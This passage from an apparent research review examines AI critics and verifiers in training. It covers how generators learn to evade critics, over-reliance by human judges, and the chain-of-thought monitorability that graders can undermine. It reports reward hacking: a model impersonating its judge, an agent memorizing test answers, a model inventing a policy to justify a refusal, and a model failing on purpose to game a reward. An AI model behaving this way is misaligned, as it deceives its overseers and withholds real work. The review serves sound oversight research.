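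Kirchner and colleagues' alternative, checkability training, uses a small model, the verifier, as a stand-in for a human reader. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, then writes solutions that the verifier should accept, which are meant to be correct when its role is "helpful" and incorrect when its role is "sneaky". The next round's verifier also trains on these solutions, so it learns to catch the tricks that worked before.

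The most successful reward depended on how far a solution's verifier score was above the average for the batch:

| Solution | Reward to the helpful prover | Reward to the sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, score above average by s | s | −s |
| Incorrect, score above average by s | −s | s |
| Score at or below average | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution therefore gets no reward if the verifier doesn't rate it as convincing. This pushes the helpful prover to show its work in a form that a weaker reader can check.

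Over several rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and were correct much more often, though still less often than those of the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

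The method worked only when the verifier was much weaker than the prover, with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of its pretraining compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the resulting solutions were good but hard for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused this. If they are right, a shared critic would be a poor stand-in for a human reader, because it is always as large as its generator.

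### When judges rely too much on the model

Even a critic that is usually right can weaken oversight if people stop checking what it says. Over-reliance means following wrong advice in cases that one would have judged correctly alone. Its effect on average accuracy depends on how often the advice is wrong:

net effect = share of right advice × gain when right − share of wrong advice × loss when wrong

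Suppose the advice is right 90% of the time. If it raises judges' accuracy by 10 points when it is right and lowers it by 30 points when it is wrong, the average gain is 9 − 3, or 6 points. The judges do better overall, but much worse when the model has made a mistake, which is when oversight matters most.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether legal cases met a list of requirements. Those with an AI assistant followed some of its incorrect recommendations but caught most of them. They gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the incorrect ones. On most requirements they also did better than the assistant working alone, so they can't have simply agreed with it.

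In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with the help of GPT-4, which got 75% of them right. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it. Reading the arguments made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall.

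A second experiment in the same paper was closer to self-critique. Participants researched GPT-4's long answers online, and one group also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

The same researchers also reanalyzed a more optimistic 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy can beat both the person and the model without any skill at spotting the model's mistakes, but it will help less as models become able to answer every question the judges can.

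AI advice seems to help people least when the model is wrong, which is when they most need help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right. On the 76 it got wrong, the rise was only 5.3 points and was not statistically significant.

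The form of the advice also affects how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with an AI assistant on cases where the model's confidence was fairly low. They relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict with either its evidence and reasoning or its confidence. There was no statistically significant over-reliance when they saw the verdict alone or no verdict. Showing two opposing outputs as a debate also seemed to reduce over-reliance.

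A critique might therefore be safer if it identifies a specific passage and what to check there, without an overall verdict or a confidence score. In the 2022 assistance experiment, judges saw each critique next to a score from the model for how helpful the critique was. Nobody tested whether judges would have accepted fewer invalid critiques without the scores.

Critiques may also make human judges less independent of one another. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and different reviewers, this could easily be chance. But if sharing a critique makes judges' ratings more alike, adding judges will do less to catch the critique's mistakes. *Stop Automating Peer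 Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls for user studies on whether reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on.

Most of these experiments gave people verdicts, answers or arguments rather than critiques like CriticGPT's. A critique that names a specific line of code is easier to check than a verdict, so over-reliance might be weaker with critiques. But CriticGPT's users still let invented bugs through, which suggests that over-reliance does not disappear.

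### Telling informed judges from persuaded ones

A judge who rejects a flawed answer may have understood the flaw, or may have believed a false criticism that happened to lead to the right verdict. In another invented example, judges read critiques of 100 flawed solutions. With critic A, they reject 80 and can name the real error in 72 of those. With critic B, they also reject 80 but can name the real error in only 36. An experiment that recorded only verdicts would score the two critics equally. But critic B mostly persuaded the judges without showing them the real error, and similar false criticisms could lead them to reject sound solutions too.

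To separate the two, researchers need to know what, if anything, is wrong with each solution. *FindTheFlaws* provides this information in five datasets. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and the fifth is a mixed set with questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed that solutions were correct or identified their errors, often down to the step or sentence. Models made some errors by accident, and people or models introduced others on purpose.

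The annotations can also show why an oversight method stops working on harder problems. If judges become less accurate, they may be struggling to follow true criticisms, or the critics may be making more false ones. Clearer explanations might help in the first case, but in the second they would only make the false criticisms more convincing.

In one of the programming tests, Recchia and colleagues gave models and human experts arguments that reached the right verdict on a program but misdescribed its errors. Both often missed these subtle mistakes. The best model correctly explained what was wrong with the argument 40% of the time, and the experts 26%, with a model deciding whether each explanation matched the expert's. On a broader set of faulty arguments about programs, the figures were 77% and 60%. The experts often disagreed with one another, so some of the cases may have been ambiguous.

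A judge faces the same difficulty when a critic gives correct verdicts for bad reasons, as Tang and colleagues' critic often did before they rewarded it for revisions. Recchia and colleagues tested models and experts on these datasets, but not people assisted by critics. Researchers could use the same annotated solutions to compare a shared critic with a separate one. They could ask judges to describe the error in each solution in their own words, then count how often the judges identify the actual error.

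## What happens when answers are trained against the critic

A critic can become less useful to human judges even if it never changes. When developers reward a generator for answers that the critic approves, training removes the flaws that the critic reports and leaves the ones it misses. The critic's approval is then weaker evidence that an answer is sound.

### Which flaws survive training

In a hypothetical example, a generator writes 100 answers, and 40 of them have a flaw. The critic catches 30 of the flawed answers and never raises a false alarm. The critic's weights stay fixed while the generator is trained to produce answers the critic approves.

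| Stage | Sound answers | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | Recall | Approved answers that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 14% |
| After some training | 88 | 2 | 10 | 17% | 10% |
| After much more training | 74 | 1 | 25 | 4% | 25% |

Before training, 40% of answers are flawed, compared with 14% of those the critic approves. After some training, 12% of answers are flawed, compared with 10% of those the critic approves. The answers are much better, but the critic's approval now gives the judge almost no help in finding the remaining flaws.

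With more training, the answers can get worse again. An answer with a flaw the critic misses earns the same reward as a sound one, so such answers can become more common if they are easier to produce. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rising score on a check as a sign of over-optimization if performance on an independent assessment falls at the same time. The third row fits that description, but the second doesn't, because the answers there did improve. A developer who watches only for over-optimization would therefore get no warning at the second row that the critic has already lost most of its value.

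Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed over-optimization in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller, frozen Gemini model judging whether each final answer was right. They used the correct answers only for measurement. As training went on, the reward rose while the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The trained model's accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then fell.

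Comments impersonating the judge model appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. So although its weights were frozen, it checked the solutions less thoroughly.

The same thing can happen without any training, if an agent keeps revising its work until it passes a check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features. Hidden tests combined those features, as a real user would. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates tended to be larger on bigger projects. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up memorized answers to the test inputs.

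### Passing a check without meaning to cheat

This selection effect doesn't require the model to intend anything. Most of the gap in *SpecBench* may reflect ordinary incomplete work, such as features that run separately but fail to share data. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that lack of skill accounts for much of it. The memorizing compiler is harder to explain by lack of skill.

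A model that deliberately avoids a check would use what it knows about the reviewer to choose flaws that the reviewer is likely to miss. If the surviving flaws are just the ones that one critic misses, a developer should be able to catch many of them by adding a second critic that misses different flaws. But a model that is deliberately avoiding detection might adapt to the second critic as well.

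One way to tell them apart is to give the model the same programming task several times, describing a different reviewer each time. One description might mention only security checks and another only speed. If the flaws shift to whatever the described reviewer doesn't check, past selection alone can't explain the shift.

Behavior aimed at the reviewer doesn't prove intent to deceive either. The impersonations in Kenton and colleagues' experiment were clearly aimed at the judge model, but trial and error could have produced them. Once such a comment happens to earn a higher reward, training makes it more common, even if the model has no such intent.

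### What shared weights might add

If the generator and the critic share weights, they also share gaps in knowledge, so the critic is likely to miss more flaws from the start. The generator may also be better at predicting what the critic will miss. Kirchner and colleagues suspected this when their method failed with a verifier as large as the prover. In a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz said that using one model for both roles "poses the risk of models avoiding the code reviewer by default".

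Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a grader that was the same model as the generator at the start of training. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments, and a stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert. The expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps. At its best, this training achieved 8% of the possible improvement on stories and 39% on experiment plans. Ye and Benton did not compare the graders with equally capable ones from another model family, so the result doesn't show how much of the problem came from using the same model.

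Sharing weights may also have an advantage, because the critic can keep up as the generator changes. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, one model learned to write solutions and to argue against them, and the smaller judge model read both before deciding. If the solution earned a reward of r, the critique earned 1 − r. The judge model's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than without a critic, and the solutions reached a slightly higher peak accuracy:

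| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge model alone | 72.6% |
| Judge model with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward for matching the known answer | 77.3% |

In preliminary runs, using a frozen critic worked no better than using none, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the generator. The experiment supports training the critic continuously, but it doesn't show that sharing weights helps, because two separate models could also train alongside each other. Separate models would double the memory needed, while sharing weights may make the two roles interfere with each other's learning.

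The opposed rewards probably matter more. The Cohere model also used shared weights, but it received more reward for approving its own answers, whereas the DeepMind critic received more when the judge model rejected the answers. Slower training may also explain part of the improvement, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for the runs with a critic, and only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions.

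This critic would also need changes before it could help people. Without a length limit, it won almost every case by writing long critiques, which the judge model tended to favor. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, which left little room to explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge model, the critic often made up quotations or claimed that the solution was based on a misreading of the question. Prompting the critic to confirm correct solutions had little lasting effect, because it received no reward when the judge accepted a solution.

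### OpenAI's code reviewer

By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was checking more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) a day from outside the company, as well as every one inside it. Many of these changes come from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the same underlying model as the reviewer.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the check used to train a generator should differ from the reviewer whose comments people read. During training, a false alarm costs little, so the check can favor recall and flag anything suspicious. It can also use extra information about the task. The reviewer has to infer what a developer meant from incomplete instructions, and people will stop using it if it wastes their time, so OpenAI favors precision. They judge whether a comment is worth making by this formula:

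value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later work, checking any comment takes an overseer 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is worth making only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. During training, nobody has to check the comment. If a false alarm is only as harmful as losing 2 minutes, the threshold drops to about 3%. The same model could serve both purposes, but it would need a very different threshold for commenting in each.

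Trębacz and colleagues warn that using a single verifier for both purposes could make it fail at both. A generator that learns to score well with the verifier might write overly cautious or stylized code, which would frustrate users and make later review less useful. So they train the reviewer as a separate task within Codex's training.

This gives the reviewer a different reward from the generator, although the two still share weights. It doesn't fully protect the reviewer from the selection effect. If the check used in training catches most of the flaws that the reviewer would report, training will have removed the flaws easiest for the reviewer to catch before the reviewer sees the code. The flaws that both checks miss will remain. The separation could also narrow, since Trębacz said in the talk that using the reviewer in practice provides extra training signals for reward models.

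### Whether the reviewer has lost value

According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Pull request authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

These figures measure how useful the comments are, whereas selection mainly reduces the share of flaws that the reviewer finds. In the invented example, every report from the critic is correct at all three stages, even though the critic's recall falls from 75% to 4%. The 36% figure is also hard to interpret because Trębacz and colleagues give no matching figure for human-written pull requests, and because a reviewer will make fewer comments both when the code improves and when the reviewer misses more flaws.

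The seven-point difference in how often authors changed their code has several possible explanations. The reviewer's comments on Codex's code may be less accurate or concern smaller problems. People may also be less willing to keep working on a change they didn't write.

A code change doesn't prove that a comment was right either. Authors often make the change with Codex's help, so the same model may write the code, criticize it and correct it. People may also ignore correct comments. Trębacz recalled several comments on old code that seemed wrong but turned out to be right after an hour of investigation.

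In another experiment, Trębacz and colleagues measured recall directly. They took problems that an earlier reviewer model had found and people had confirmed, and tested how many the current reviewer found with different amounts of computation. Even with a small fraction of the computation the generator had used, it found a large share of the serious problems. But it found fewer in model-written code than in human-written code, and its recall on model-written code fell faster with less computation.

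This is what we would expect if training had already removed the easier flaws from model-written code, although the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to review. The test also excludes flaws that the earlier reviewer missed, which are the most important cases for the selection effect, so the results can't show how often both generations of reviewer miss the same flaws.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code and human-written code, "suggesting that oversight is not being meaningfully weakened". They also acknowledge that there is "no clean direct measurement" of whether the model is learning to get around its own checks. Their evidence supports the claim that the reviewer's comments on Codex's code are still worth reading. It doesn't show that the reviewer finds as large a share of the flaws as it would if the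 generator had different weights or training. The reviewer does better on human-written code in both comparisons they report, so a modest loss is quite possible.

They also report fewer cases in which approved code later needed a bug fix. This evidence is more relevant, because later fixes can reveal flaws that the reviewer missed. But they give no numbers and do not separate Codex's code from human-written code. Better evidence would come from running one frozen reviewer on code from successive versions of Codex and counting the flaws that later testing or use revealed.

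More recent figures from outside OpenAI show no sign that its reviewer is more lenient with Codex's code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, analyzed public projects up to April 2026. OpenAI's reviewer left an average of 0.89 comments per pull request on 37,247 pull requests by Codex, and 0.91 on 5,485 by other AI products. Three other products' reviewers left an average of 58–65% more comments on their own product's code, mostly because a few pull requests received very many.

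But a reviewer can leave many comments and still miss the flaws it shares with the generator. The GitHub data has no independent record of which flaws were present, and two products may run on the same model. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose planting known flaws in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model, a related model or an independent one. That would compare the reviewers better than comment counts do, but planted flaws may not resemble the ones that survive training.

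### When graders saw the model's reasoning

OpenAI faced a similar problem of evidence in 2026, when it discovered that it had accidentally let graders see some models' chains of thought during training. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Overseers can read it for signs of bad intentions, but if graders penalize suspicious reasoning, the model may learn not to write such reasoning down.

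*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's inquiry into the accidental grading of models' reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that a general measure of how well overseers can monitor the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, and its reviewer estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern about deploying the affected models.

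The remaining concern is that averages can hide rare effects. The affected grader scored about 1.5% of the training transcripts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In Redwood's hypothetical case, the model mentions a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those transcripts and gets a lower score each time. Over a very large training run, it could learn not to mention the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning. Redwood thought it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had taught the models to suppress such statements. OpenAI's figures for its code reviewer are also averages, so they could miss a rare but serious kind of flaw.

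The remedies differ, however. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes the chain of thought as a private space in which training does not punish the model for what it thinks. A developer can preserve that space by hiding the reasoning from graders. But code and critiques both have to be graded, because code has to meet some standard during training and a critic has to learn which critiques are good. The developer can still keep some critics out of the generator's training entirely.

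### Keeping one critic out of training

A second critic, kept out of training, can reveal when a generator is exploiting the critic it is trained against. If the training critic approves more and more answers while the second critic finds more flaws in them, the generator has probably learned to produce flaws that the training critic misses.

An independent check works only if the two critics miss different flaws. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against small judge models and then had a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, assess the results. The check worked when the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, because the larger judge's scores fell while the generator's training scores kept rising.

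When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the larger judge also gave the answers high scores, but the answers were not good. One model had learned to refuse a request, invent a policy that forbade it, and then declare its refusal appropriate. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred its creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The larger judge had supplied the scores and reasoning used to train these small judges, so it may have passed on its own weaknesses. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training.

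The developer also has to avoid using the held-out critic to choose between answers or between versions of the generator, because repeated selection favors answers whose flaws the critic misses. In *SpecBench*, Codex had its largest gap between scores on visible and hidden tests under a search method that kept whichever program scored best on the visible tests. Limiting the number of attempts can help. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes a reviewer of risky actions that stops an agent's run after repeated denials.

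The most obvious drawback of holding out a critic is that the generator can't learn from its reports. If the critic finds that the generator often mishandles passwords, the developer will want to train that flaw away. Training against the critic's reports would reduce the flaws it can detect, but a later lack of reports about passwords would be weaker evidence that the generator handles them correctly. The developer could instead use tests or examples from another source, which takes more work.

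A held-out critic can also become outdated as the generator starts making new kinds of mistakes. The developer can train the critic on the generator's latest answers, with people identifying the flaws, as long as the critic's verdicts don't influence the generator's training. The critic needs its own weights for this, so the developer has to pay to train and run a second model.

Human labels add to the expense. Ye and Benton's results suggest how many a developer might need, although their expert was a model. When they regularly retrained the grader on new expert feedback, it became much harder to exploit. For story writing, the version that used the fewest expert assessments needed 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more at each update, and achieved about 80% of the possible improvement. If each assessment took fifty minutes, as code critiques took OpenAI's contractors, the first 3,000 would take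 2,500 hours.

The developer also needs some expert assessments to find out whether the grader still works. Ye and Benton needed roughly a thousand to measure the grader's agreement with the expert reliably. Assessments used to retrain the grader can't also test it independently, so a developer with a fixed budget has to give up some improvement in the answers to test the grader.

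## Evidence that training both skills together improves both

If a developer keeps the critic separate from the generator's training, the critic needs its own budget and can fall behind as the generator changes. Training one model in both roles might solve both problems. Supporters of this approach can argue that the critic keeps pace with the generator, that it can use what the generator has learned, and that practice at finding errors makes a model better at both answering and critiquing.

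### Three arguments for sharing

A critic that stops learning can get worse as the generator improves. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), researchers kept training a generator while leaving its verifier unchanged, and the verifier's error rate rose above 35%. Updating both gave the best results on all five benchmarks. In *V1* (2026), one model learned to write programs and to compare pairs of them. It did better on every benchmark when trained on programs it had just written than on programs the base model had written before training. Dash and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect, with fresh samples raising their shared model's score from 75.6% to 76.3%.

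As with Kenton and colleagues' critic, though, a separate model could learn from the same answers, so the case for sharing weights needs other evidence.

Knowledge is a better candidate for what carries over between the two skills, and it was Saunders and colleagues' reason for training one model in both roles. If a model learns while training to answer questions that a theorem needs an extra condition, the same model may notice when an answer it is critiquing leaves the condition out. But this assumes that the model can use what it learned by answering when it checks answers, and more recent experiments suggest that it only sometimes can.

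Practice at finding errors could help the generator more directly, because a model that detects a wrong step while writing can fix it. However, a generator can get some of this benefit from outside criticism. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a generator revised its answers after feedback from a frozen verifier and earned a reward when the final version was correct. Its first attempts also improved, even without the verifier.

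### Learning to check instead of learning to answer

The clearest evidence that practice at checking answers improves a model's answers comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for right answers and the other only for judging correctly whether its own answers were right.

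To train the second version, the researchers had the current model write several answers to each problem, and a program checked them against the known solution. They discarded malformed answers and any problem on which every attempt had failed, then picked equal numbers of right and wrong answers from a variety of problems. The model read a problem with one of these answers and judged whether the answer was correct. Approving everything would have earned only half the possible reward, so this model had no incentive to drift towards doing so as the Cohere model did.

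The table shows the models' average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and the accuracy of their verdicts on solutions by a different model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model size | Right answers, trained to answer | Right answers, trained to check | Right verdicts, untrained | Right verdicts, trained to answer | Right verdicts, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
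| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained only to check answered about as well as the models trained to answer. They also wrote less, with the largest using about a quarter as many tokens per problem.

The six-benchmark comparison has no scores for the untrained models, so it doesn't show whether answer training, which checking training matched, improved the answers at all. A smaller test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model does include those scores. Chen and colleagues took the most common answer from 32 attempts at each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems. This answer was right 52.2% of the time before training, 54.2% after answer training and 55.2% after checking training. On a set of olympiad problems, the figures were 22.4%, 23.4%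 and 25.8%. In this test, checking training improved the model's answers by only about three percentage points, and answer training improved them by one or two, so matching answer training required only a small gain.

In the other direction, answer training did not make the smallest model better at judging its own answers. When the models judged another model's solutions, answer training made almost no difference for the smallest, hurt the middle one, and helped the largest nearly as much as checking training did. Perhaps only larger models can use what they learn by answering to check better, but three models are too few to establish that.

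Chen and colleagues also tested whether the smallest model's verdicts on its own answers were useful, by counting them alongside the votes. After training on answering questions, the verdicts lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH500 and 2.2 points on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. After training on checking answers, they raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH500 and 1.4 points on the olympiad set, and made no difference on Minerva.

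A model trained only to answer could therefore end up catching a smaller share of its own errors. Suppose it gets 40 of 100 answers wrong and catches half of those errors, leaving 20 for a human judge to find. After answer training, it gets only 30 wrong, but the errors are subtler and its checking has not improved, so it catches 30% of them. The judge now has 21 errors to find, even though the model's answers are more often correct. If practice at checking brought the model's recall back up to 50%, only 15 would remain. Gains like this made the shared critic worth choosing in the earlier break-even example.

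Training a model to check answers may also help it recover from errors in its own reasoning, where Tsui found a blind spot. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 cut short an untrained model's solutions to 1,545 problems and insert mistakes, then asked models to continue from there. The model trained to check recovered much more often than the untrained one, while training to answer made little difference. The researchers did not repeat the test with the mistakes attributed to someone else, so their results don't show whether the gap Tsui measured had narrowed.

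Finally, they trained models in both roles and compared three schedules.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Checking first, then answering | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating between the two | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating between training the model to answer and training it to check produced the best answer scores at every size, though at 3 billion parameters it tied with training only on checking (29.5%). Combining the two in every step lowered the largest model's score by 1.7 points. These scores don't measure the quality of the critiques. The training reward depended only on the verdict, and no human judge used the models' explanations.

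### A critic that became a better generator

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, found a similar benefit in a model that answers questions about images. They trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B on about 40,000 pairs of answers written by other models. A person or a GPT model had labeled which answer in each pair was better, or marked them as equally good. The model reasoned about each pair and picked an answer. Nine-tenths of its reward was for matching the label, and the rest was for using the required format.

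The original data also contained explanations written by GPT. Wang and colleagues removed them so that the model would work out its own reasons instead of copying GPT's. The reward did not depend on whether the model's reasons were good.

They also had 70,000 examples for training the model to answer questions and compared several ways of combining the two sets. The answering score below is an average over 22 benchmarks. The judging score is an average over two tests in which the model picks the better of two answers.

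| Training | Answering | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 61.3 |
| Judging only | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| Answering only | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Both mixed together | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| Judging, then answering | 56.5 | 62.9 |
| Answering, then judging | 57.5 | 64.9 |

Training the model only as a judge raised its answering score by 3 points, almost as much as training on answers did. The paper's headline figure of 5.7% is a relative gain in an average that also includes the judging tests. Little of the improvement came from learning to reason in the required format. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the format alone, the overall average rose by 0.4 points, compared with 3.1 points for the full reward.

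Training the model to answer, by contrast, made it worse at judging than it was before any training. Three other models that developers built from the same base model and trained to answer also scored lower on judging than the base model, one of them by a wide margin.

The table also includes a comparison that comes close to isolating the effect of joint training. One model was trained only to judge, and another was trained to answer and then to judge, with the same base model and judging data. The second model gave the best answers of all but scored 3.2 points lower than the first on judging. This counts against the idea that a critic benefits from what the generator has learned. However, the difference is small and comes from two benchmarks, and the jointly trained model was still a better judge than the untrained one.

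Those benchmarks use other models' answers, so Wang and colleagues also tested the models on their own. Each model wrote 128 answers to a question and then chose one through a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons. Choosing this way raised the average accuracy of the model trained only to judge from 54.9% to 64.0% across five benchmarks. When the untrained base model chose from the same answers, accuracy reached only 59.4%, so training had improved the model's judgement of its own work.

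The model trained to answer and then to judge started higher, at 57.2%, but had lost its lead by the end, when it scored 63.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its weaker judging, although better answers may also be harder to choose between. Both models could have scored much higher, because at least one of the 128 answers was right for over 90% of the questions.

The study included no people using the model's judgements. Its critic also learned only to compare answers, not to judge a single one.

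### How DeepSeek trains a model to report its own flaws

DeepSeekMath-V2 is more ambitious, because Shao and colleagues rewarded the explanation of a flaw as well as the verdict. They built the system in stages.

The researchers first collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs. A model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The verifier listed each proof's problems and then scored it, and it received a higher reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score.

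This left a loophole. A verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, list problems that did not exist and still earn the full reward. So the mathematicians also rated the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used these ratings to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems are real and justify the score. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the verifier's reward became:

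verifier reward = (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's rating

The verifier now earns little or no reward for a correct score backed by invented problems. The average rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained equally accurate. Checking only the scores would have missed this improvement, which may be what matters most to a human reader. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these ratings, so the true improvement may be smaller.

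The verifier then graded the generator's proofs and its analyses of them, and the generator's reward combined the two:

generator reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × rating of the self-analysis

The table shows what this pays, assuming correct formatting and a top rating for the analysis whenever the self-score is right.

| Proof's true score | Score the generator gives itself | Reward |
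|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator always gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and a higher one still for fixing it. A separate copy of the model does the grading, so the generator can't raise its reward by judging its own work more leniently.

As the generator improves, its proofs contain subtler flaws, and the verifier may miss them on a single reading. To keep the verifier ahead of the generator, Shao and colleagues have it analyze each new proof many times. When an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier assesses that analysis several times, and the majority verdict determines whether it is valid. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label. If none of the reported problems is valid, the proof is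 labeled correct. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

The next verifier trains on these labels, starting from a model that combines the proof-writing and checking skills learned so far. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic process replaced human labeling completely.

Repeated readings allow the automatic labelling to catch flaws that the verifier usually misses, but not flaws that it never detects. If the verifier detects a certain flaw in one reading out of five, it has a 97% chance of detecting it at least once in 16 independent readings, and the resulting label can train the next verifier to catch it more reliably. But if the verifier never detects the flaw, the proof is labelled correct, and the next verifier learns to approve proofs with that flaw. In quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, which suggests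 that such cases were uncommon in these competition problems.

Shao and colleagues had the final model write 32 proofs for each of a set of olympiad problems and rate its own work. The proofs it rated highest were much better than average. Their own verifier scored the proofs in that test, but mathematicians graded the best proofs in the competition tests. When the model had not fully solved a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proof.

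That is encouraging evidence that a model can describe its own flaws after training in both roles. But Shao and colleagues compared it with other companies' models, not with a version that used a separate model for each role, so they can't tell whether using one model for both helped. The second check and the reward for honesty would work with separate models too.

Before the labeling became automatic, human annotators used the verifier's analyses to find possible problems in the proofs. Shao and colleagues intended this to make annotation more efficient, but they give no figures for how much time it saved or how many more flaws the annotators found.

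### When one skill gets in the way of the other

Joint training can go wrong even when the critic's verdicts are checked against the truth. *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on the sum of two rewards, one for right answers and one for accurate self-assessment. The model learned to give an obviously wrong answer and rate it very low, which earned the self-assessment reward but sacrificed the reward for right answers.

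A simplified example shows why this can be worthwhile. Suppose each reward is worth one point, and the model has a 40% chance of solving a problem but can't tell afterwards whether it has. If it tries and then rejects its answer, it earns an average of 0.4 points for the answer and 0.6 for the verdict. If it fails on purpose and rejects its answer, it is certain to earn the same total of 1 point, so it has no reason to try. DeepSeek's unequal weights make trying worth more. Failing on purpose then earns 0.24 points, while trying earns up to 0.45 on average, even if the model rejects its answer.

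The researchers fixed the problem by applying the reward for answers only to the part of the output that contained the answer, and the reward for self-assessment only to the score.

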